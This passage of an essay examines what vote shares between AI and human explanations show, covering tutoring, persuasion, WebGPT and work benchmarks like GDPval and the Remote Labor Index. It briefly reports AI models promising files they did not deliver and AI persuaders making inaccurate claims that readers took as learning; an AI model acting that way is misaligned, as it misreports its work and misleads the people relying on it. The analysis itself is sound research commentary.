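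| Result in the 2024 version | AI tutor | Active class |
|---|---|---|
| Median score before the lesson (both groups together) | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Median score after the lesson | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Time spent learning | 49 minutes (median) | 60 minutes |
| "I felt engaged" (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| "I felt motivated" on difficult questions (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Students gained 1.75 points with the AI tutor and 0.75 in class, so by this measure they learned more than twice as much with the tutor. They also felt more engaged and motivated with the tutor, but they didn't enjoy the lesson significantly more. Eighty-three percent said the tutor's explanations were at least as good as the human instructors'.

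That 83% is close to a vote share, and the test scores also favored the AI tutor. But the scores reflect the whole lesson, in which students could work at their own pace and get immediate answers to their questions. The researchers also gave the tutor complete step-by-step solutions and built a platform that led students through each part of a problem. There were 174 test results after the active class but only 142 after the AI lesson. If less motivated students were more likely to skip the lesson at home, the missing results would tilt the comparison toward the tutor. Kestin and colleagues adjusted for earlier test scores, which may not capture motivation.

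### What readers do with an explanation

Some explanations are meant to help people make a decision. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a few facts about the person and GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. Some got no explanation, while others also read GPT-4o's explanation of its prediction in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

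People followed the AI's prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone, but none of the explanations made their decisions more accurate. They followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and the effects on accuracy can nearly cancel out. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time, and an explanation makes people 5 points more likely to follow a right prediction and 10 points more likely to follow a wrong one. Their accuracy rises by 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points and falls by 0.3 × 10 = 3 points, a net gain of only 0.5 points.

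In earlier research that Marusich and colleagues describe, people found AI-written stories about a prediction more convincing than the technical explanation alone in at least 90% of cases. The two results are compatible because an explanation can be convincing without helping the reader spot a wrong prediction. A vote on which explanation is more convincing wouldn't reveal this problem. The experiment didn't include human-written explanations, so it can't show whether those would have helped more.

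Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, compared how human and AI explanations affected what people did next. The explanations covered how to respond when a child makes a mistake in mathematics. The human version was a three-step guide that earlier researchers had developed from interviews with four expert tutors. GPT-4o wrote the AI version, its own guide to how experts think, after reading 320 tutoring conversations that included replies by experts.

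In the experiment, 456 participants with no experience of tutoring mathematics studied one of the guides or none, then each replied to five children's mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring. Participants without a guide scored 0.84 points below experts who had replied to the same mistakes. Those with the human guide scored 0.43 points below the experts, and those with the AI guide scored 0.09 points above them. The difference between the two guides, 0.517 points, is statistically significant.

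Most of that difference came from caring, where the AI guide's advantage was 0.818 points. The difference in usefulness, which the researchers defined as helping children find and correct the mistake themselves, was not significant. The first step in the AI guide is to acknowledge the child's effort, while encouragement is one of several options in the human guide. About 60% of the replies from people who had read the AI guide opened with a phrase such as "Good try". The AI guide therefore changed what people wrote, but there is little evidence that it made them better at explaining mathematics.

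The scores are also uncertain because GPT-4o both wrote the guide and judged the replies. A different model, Grok 4 Fast, produced a similar pattern. Experienced human tutors rated a separate sample, and their ratings correlated strongly with GPT-4o's for caring (0.79) but only moderately for usefulness (0.54). A guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing the conversations worked no better than the human one, so the AI's explanation depended on the experts' own replies. Cho and colleagues didn't ask participants which guide they preferred or test whether children learned from the replies.

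### A study with both votes and tests

None of these studies collected both pairwise votes and test scores for the same human and AI texts. A study that did could use 40 questions from a school science course. For each question, a language model would write one explanation and a teacher with enough time would write another. A specialist would then correct any errors in both so that differences in accuracy don't affect the result.

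Next, 400 pupils who are new to the topic would take a short test of what they already know. Each pupil would then read explanations for 20 of the questions, ten by teachers and ten by the model, chosen at random. After each explanation, the pupil would answer a question that requires using the idea, such as why pipes burst in a frost. A week later, the pupils would answer new questions on the same ideas, because an advantage can fade. According to *The causal effects of artificial intelligence use on metacognition*, the benefits of AI tutoring were clearest on problems similar to those students had practiced, and weak on new topics and after a delay.

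Other pupils of the same age would read both explanations for a question and vote. They can't be the pupils who take the main test, because someone who has read both explanations may have learned from both. Half of these voters would vote right after reading, and the other half after trying the test question. If the second group's votes matched the test scores better, part of the problem with ordinary votes would be that voters haven't yet tried to use what they read. Teachers would vote separately on which explanation they would give to a pupil.

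With 400 pupils, about 100 would read each explanation. If 70% of readers answer correctly after one explanation and 60% after the other, the ten-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the study couldn't reliably show which explanation in a single pair is better. The average difference over all 40 pairs would have a margin of error of only about two points. Researchers could also check whether explanations that win a large share of the votes tend to produce higher scores, although the uncertainty in each pair would make that relationship look weaker than it is.

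Suppose the AI explanations win 75% of the votes, and pupils answer 66% of questions correctly after reading them and 65% after reading the teachers' explanations. The votes would then be a sound measure of what readers like but almost no evidence of which explanations teach better. If the scores were 72% and 60% instead, the votes would have favored the explanations that taught more, at least for these pupils and questions.

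The same design could help resolve the dispute about style. Researchers would add two more versions of each AI explanation, one with padding and one as a list, and recruit another 400 pupils to read them. If the padded version wins more votes but doesn't improve test scores, that would be a good reason to adjust the vote share for length added by padding. If the list wins more votes and improves scores, adjusting for lists would discount a format that helps pupils learn.

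## What a vote share says about AI capability

Even if the AI explanations in a study are accurate and pupils learn from them, a 75% vote share describes particular texts by particular writers. People who quote the number often draw a larger conclusion, that AI explains better than people do. The conclusion needs four premises:

- The questions are typical of what people want explained.
- The human answers show what people can do.
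- The votes track what matters in an explanation.
- The result carries over to other tasks.

Each premise has a reasonable defense. The one about the human answers deserves the most attention, because researchers choose which human answers the AI is compared with, and a different choice can turn a win for the AI into a loss.

### Whether the questions are typical

A study's questions are easy to defend if its claim is limited to questions of that kind. The law professors wrote questions that students commonly ask, and an AI that answers them well is useful even if it fails on rare ones. A claim about all student questions would go beyond what the study tested.

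OpenAI's WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that could search the web. Voters preferred its answers to human ones on questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, *WebGPT*, 2021). But it did worse than people on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that people with common misconceptions tend to answer wrongly. Its answers there were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, it replied that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought."

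The TruthfulQA questions aren't typical either. They were designed to be tricky, and researchers scored the answers for truth instead of collecting votes. But anyone who concluded from the Reddit questions that WebGPT generally answers questions better than people do would have been wrong.

### One system, two human opponents

In Nakano and colleagues' tests on Reddit questions, WebGPT won 56% of the votes against answers by paid contractors and 69% against the highest-voted Reddit answers, with ties counted as half a win. The contractors used the same text-only browser as the model and spent about 15 minutes on each answer. Many questions on the forum attract only a few low-effort answers.

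It is tempting to credit the whole 13-point difference to the weaker opponent, but the researchers also changed the way they collected the votes.

| | Against demonstrators | Against Reddit answers |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Both answers had them | Researchers removed them from the AI's answers |
| Voters | Contractors who knew the detailed instructions | New contractors who had never seen them |
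| Instructions | A long procedure that gave priority to avoiding unsupported claims | A short text asking about accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness |
| Checking facts | Judge whether a source or common knowledge supports each claim | Use a search engine for claims that aren't obvious |
| Writing style | Similar on both sides | Noticeably different |
| AI's vote share | 56% | 69% |

Some of these changes probably helped the AI against Reddit and others probably hurt it, so the net effect could be in either direction. Some Reddit answers relied on links, which voters weren't allowed to open, but WebGPT lost the citations that made its claims easy to trust. WebGPT had also been trained on votes cast under the long instructions, which were used in the test against the demonstrators but not in the test against Reddit.

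A direct vote between the demonstrators' answers and the Reddit answers would have measured the difference between the baselines. If odds multiply, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the two results imply that the demonstrators would have won about 64% of those votes. But that calculation also assumes that both groups of voters applied the same standard, which is doubtful because their instructions were so different.

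Nakano and colleagues consider the test against the demonstrators more meaningful, and they are right when the claim is about capability. They knew how long the demonstrators had worked and with what tools, whereas a Reddit answer might come from an expert or from someone passing the time. The Reddit baseline is still useful for comparing AI systems. An earlier system, also published in 2021, had won only 23% of its comparisons with the same kind of Reddit answers.

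The vote share also depends on how many attempts the AI gets. For each question, WebGPT wrote 64 answers, and a reward model picked the one it predicted people would like best. Voters preferred these answers to the model's single attempts 68% of the time. If odds multiply across comparisons, a single attempt would have won only about 37% of the votes against the demonstrators. Using 64 attempts is fair if the question is which system gives readers the better answer, since computer time is cheap and readers see only the final text. But the demonstrators each submitted one answer, which was not selected from a larger set of human answers.

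### Average, typical and best effort

The phrase "better than people" can refer to at least three human baselines, and each answers a different question. For the explanation of why ice floats, they might look like this:

| Baseline | Human answers | Question that the vote answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Answers by many randomly chosen chemistry teachers | Do voters prefer the AI's explanation to one by an ordinary teacher? |
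| Typical effort | What a teacher types between two lessons | Do voters prefer it to what a pupil would otherwise get? |
| Best effort | The work of an outstanding teacher who has a week and can try out drafts on pupils | Do voters prefer it to the best that people can do? |

A study can combine "average" and "effort" baselines, because the first describes who writes and the second describes the conditions they write in. The law study compared the models with the average of 16 professors who each had three minutes per answer. Neither the average nor the three-minute answers show the limits of human ability. The most successful professor matched the models even at that speed, and nobody knows how the professors would have done with an hour.

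We can at least calculate how much the extra time would have to help for the professors to win a majority. A 75% share means the AI's odds against the hurried answers are 3 to 1. Suppose the professors' careful answers would beat their hurried ones 80% of the time, or 4 to 1. If odds multiply, the AI's odds against the careful answers are 3 to 4, and it wins only 43% of the votes. If the careful answers would beat the hurried ones just 60% of the time, the AI still wins 67%. The AI keeps its majority as long as careful answers beat hurried ones less than 75% of the time. Researchers could measure how often they do without using any AI, by having professors answer the same questions twice, once in three minutes and once in an hour, and collecting votes on the pairs.

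Human explanations written with typical effort are the right baseline for many practical decisions, though critics often treat that baseline as a flaw in the study. A student who emails a professor the night before an exam will get a few quick sentences, if anything. A patient who posts on Reddit gets whatever a volunteer physician has time to type. It makes no difference to the student or the patient that the professor or physician could have written something better with a free afternoon, because neither was going to. A university deciding whether to offer an AI tutor in the evenings should compare it with the help students get in the evenings now.

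This defense works best for questions that are specific to the person asking. Many people have already explained why ice floats, and a pupil can find a textbook explanation that an author and an editor spent days on. For common questions like this, the reader's alternative to the AI may be the best existing explanation, and a fair test would then compare the AI with the textbook. The New York Times quiz did use published writing, but the AI chose the passages.

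If AI-written explanations win a vote against ones people wrote with typical effort, that is evidence that AI answers are often preferable to the help people now receive. Showing that AI has overtaken human ability would require a different test, against skilled people who have time to prepare and a reason to try hard.

### Opponents who want to win

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), from the University of Oxford, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, ran such a test for persuasion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated. The researchers then brought in stronger human persuaders in stages. They ran a tournament to find the most persuasive of 1,154 crowd workers,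 recruited professional canvassers, and hired 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the policies. All the human persuaders except the ordinary crowd workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best crowd workers | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
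| Professional canvassers | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 21 days' notice, 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 8 more hours with a tool built around the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The elite debaters changed people's minds nearly twice as much as the ordinary crowd workers, so the choice of baseline greatly affects the size of the AI's lead. But the AI beat every group. The researchers also estimated each persuader's effect individually, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI's.

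The coaching tool let the debaters practice against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. It improved their results by only 1.0 point, which could be chance (95% interval: −0.5 to 2.5). This gives some support to the view that the law professors would still have lost with an hour per answer, though the debaters, unlike the professors, were already well prepared.

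The gap closed only when Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message in 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, the AI did as well as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.6). Whether the AI is the more capable persuader therefore depends on whether speed and volume count. They do if a charity wants to know who will raise more money by text message, but not if the question is who can make the stronger case in 50 words. The law study limited the models' length but not their speed, so its 75% is closer to a comparison of quality at equal length.

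This study measured persuasion, and people can be persuaded by something false, so it doesn't show that AI also explains better than highly motivated experts. It does show that such a test is possible and that AI can win against people who are trying. To test explanations, researchers could pay prizewinning teachers to prepare for weeks, offer them a bonus for every point their readers gain on a test, and compare those gains with the gains of the AI's readers.

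### Whether votes measure the ability in question

Votes can favor an explanation that is less accurate or teaches less, so they measure only part of the ability to explain. Instructions to voters can narrow that part further. WebGPT's questions came from the forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Nakano and colleagues note that people go there for original, simplified explanations, but the researchers didn't want voters to judge the answers on those qualities. WebGPT's 69% is therefore weak evidence about who explains things more simply.

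Hackenburg and colleagues asked people who had chatted with a persuader how much they had learned. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling that they had learned a lot as accurate claims were. The share of inaccurate claims was also almost unrelated to whether people felt that the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). If readers of explanations respond similarly, a system that makes more claims could seem to explain better whether or not the claims are true.

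The best defense of votes is that the alternatives also miss things. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI on freelance projects, tried detailed scoring lists and found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, so it relied on people's overall judgment instead. Scoring lists can fail for explanations too, because a grader can tick off the facts about ice without noticing that the paragraph is baffling. Votes by people who know both the subject and the learners are reasonable evidence of ability, particularly when other measures agree with them, as the law professors' flags for harmful answers did.

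### From ninety words to a week's work

Some readers also take success with short explanations as a sign that AI can do the jobs of the people who wrote the human answers. They have some reason to, because a lawyer who writes a long memo needs much of the same knowledge and clarity as one who answers a student's question, and in the law study the models did about equally well on all four types of question. But all of those questions called for answers of about 90 words, so the study didn't test whether the models could write a long memo.

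*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test by OpenAI, uses whole pieces of work, such as spreadsheets, slide decks and legal documents. Its 1,320 tasks span 44 occupations and are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who take about seven hours per task on average. For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared an AI's work with the human's without being told which was which. They spent an average of 109 minutes on a task the first time they graded it, compared with under a minute per vote in the law study's trial runs.

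Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. It won 76% of the votes against the law professors in August 2025, but on GDPval it did worse than Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, which won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. The difference doesn't come from task length alone, because the law professors' answers were also much easier to beat than seven hours of professional work. Within GDPval, though, the models did best on tasks that take up to two hours and steadily worse as tasks got longer.

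A complete work task can go wrong in ways that a short answer can't. Patwardhan and colleagues report that Gemini and Grok often promised files they didn't deliver, ignored the data they were given or used the wrong format. GPT-5 also did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to less than half their length and left it to work out what was missing. An explanation of why ice floats doesn't require any files, and the question usually contains everything the writer needs.

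Small errors also add up over a long project. Suppose a project has 20 parts and the client rejects it if any of them is faulty. An AI that gets each part right 95% of the time, independently of the others, might easily win a vote on any single part, but it would deliver an acceptable project only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

The Remote Labor Index is harder still. Mazeika and colleagues gathered 240 freelance projects, in fields including animation, architecture and game development, that had taken people 28.9 hours on average. The score, or automation rate, is the percentage of projects in which evaluators judge that the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it. According to Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model, released in November 2026, scored 41.3%.

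This 41.3% and the 75% from the law study measure different things, as the best results on each test show. The difference between them doesn't mean that AI is better at explaining than at freelance work.

| | Law study | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work | Up to 3 minutes | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| AI succeeds if | The voter picks its answer | Its work is better or equally good | Its work is at least as good and a client would accept it |
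| Ties | Not allowed | Count as success | Count as success |
| Best result | 76% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, August 2025) | 85% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) | 41% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

Counting ties as success raises a score. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports a GDPval score of 84.9%, which combines wins and ties. If 25 percentage points of that were ties, counting each tie as half a win would lower the score to about 72%, slightly below the law study's 75%.

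The Remote Labor Index also sets a minimum standard, which a vote lacks. A poor explanation wins votes if its opponent is slightly worse, but poor work doesn't raise the index's automation rate, because a client has to find the work acceptable. Conversely, an AI that always meets the brief as well as the freelancer does, but with slightly less polish, could score close to 100% on the index and lose nearly every forced choice.

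A vote share counts every loss the same, but work that loses a comparison can still be useful. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses on GDPval, their most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but the human's was better. They called about 29% of the losses bad or worse, including roughly 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use. In 23% of ratings, they disagreed with the original grader and preferred the AI's work.

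A vote share on GDPval tasks may come from an AI judge rather than from people. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, uses GDPval tasks but has a language model pick the winner. The study tested three AI judges, and any two of them agreed on 72 to 77% of pairs. Patwardhan and colleagues found a similar rate of agreement between human experts, 71%, but AI judges could agree with each other and still differ from people.

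### How quickly a share dates

The human answers in a published study stay the same while AI models keep improving. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, the best AI agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Thirteen months later, the best rate was above 40%. Much of the increase came from one model version to the next, since Anthropic lists 17.9% for Claude Fable 5.1, the version before the top scorer.

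GDPval scores rose almost as sharply, from 47.6% in the original paper to 84.9% about half a year later. Even the later figure may be out of date. In October 2026, the news site EconoTimes reported that OpenAI had announced a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, without giving a GDPval score.

AI models improve faster than research on explanations can be published and read. The law professors voted in August 2025, and stronger models were available by the time most people read that Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations had won 75% of the votes against the professors' own. Suppose a newer model's explanations beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's 70% of the time. If odds multiply, the newer model would win 87.5% of votes against the professors. This is a rough estimate, because odds didn't multiply exactly in the law study.

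An AI's loss in an old vote is weaker evidence about current AI than a win is. In the 2023 study by Xu and colleagues, historians chose the AI's answer only 24% of the time, but that AI was a version of GPT-3, so the result is not good evidence that today's models explain history badly. A win from the same year is still informative, because if an early model could beat hurried human answers, a current one very probably can too.

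A newer or more expensive model doesn't always do better on a particular test, though. On GDPval, the costlier GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, slightly less than the standard GPT-5.5. A developer might also change a model's style in a way that voters like less, or readers might grow tired of phrases that seemed fresh when fewer people used chatbots. The human-written answers can change too, if professors start to draft them with AI.

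A high share also leaves little room to measure further progress. A model that wins 95% of the votes can gain at most five percentage points. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human work with that of increasingly strong models once shares get this high. The test would remain useful for ranking models, but the new scores would no longer measure how AI compares with people. For explanations, researchers could instead give the human writers more time or recruit better ones, which would also bring the human explanations closer to the best that people can write.
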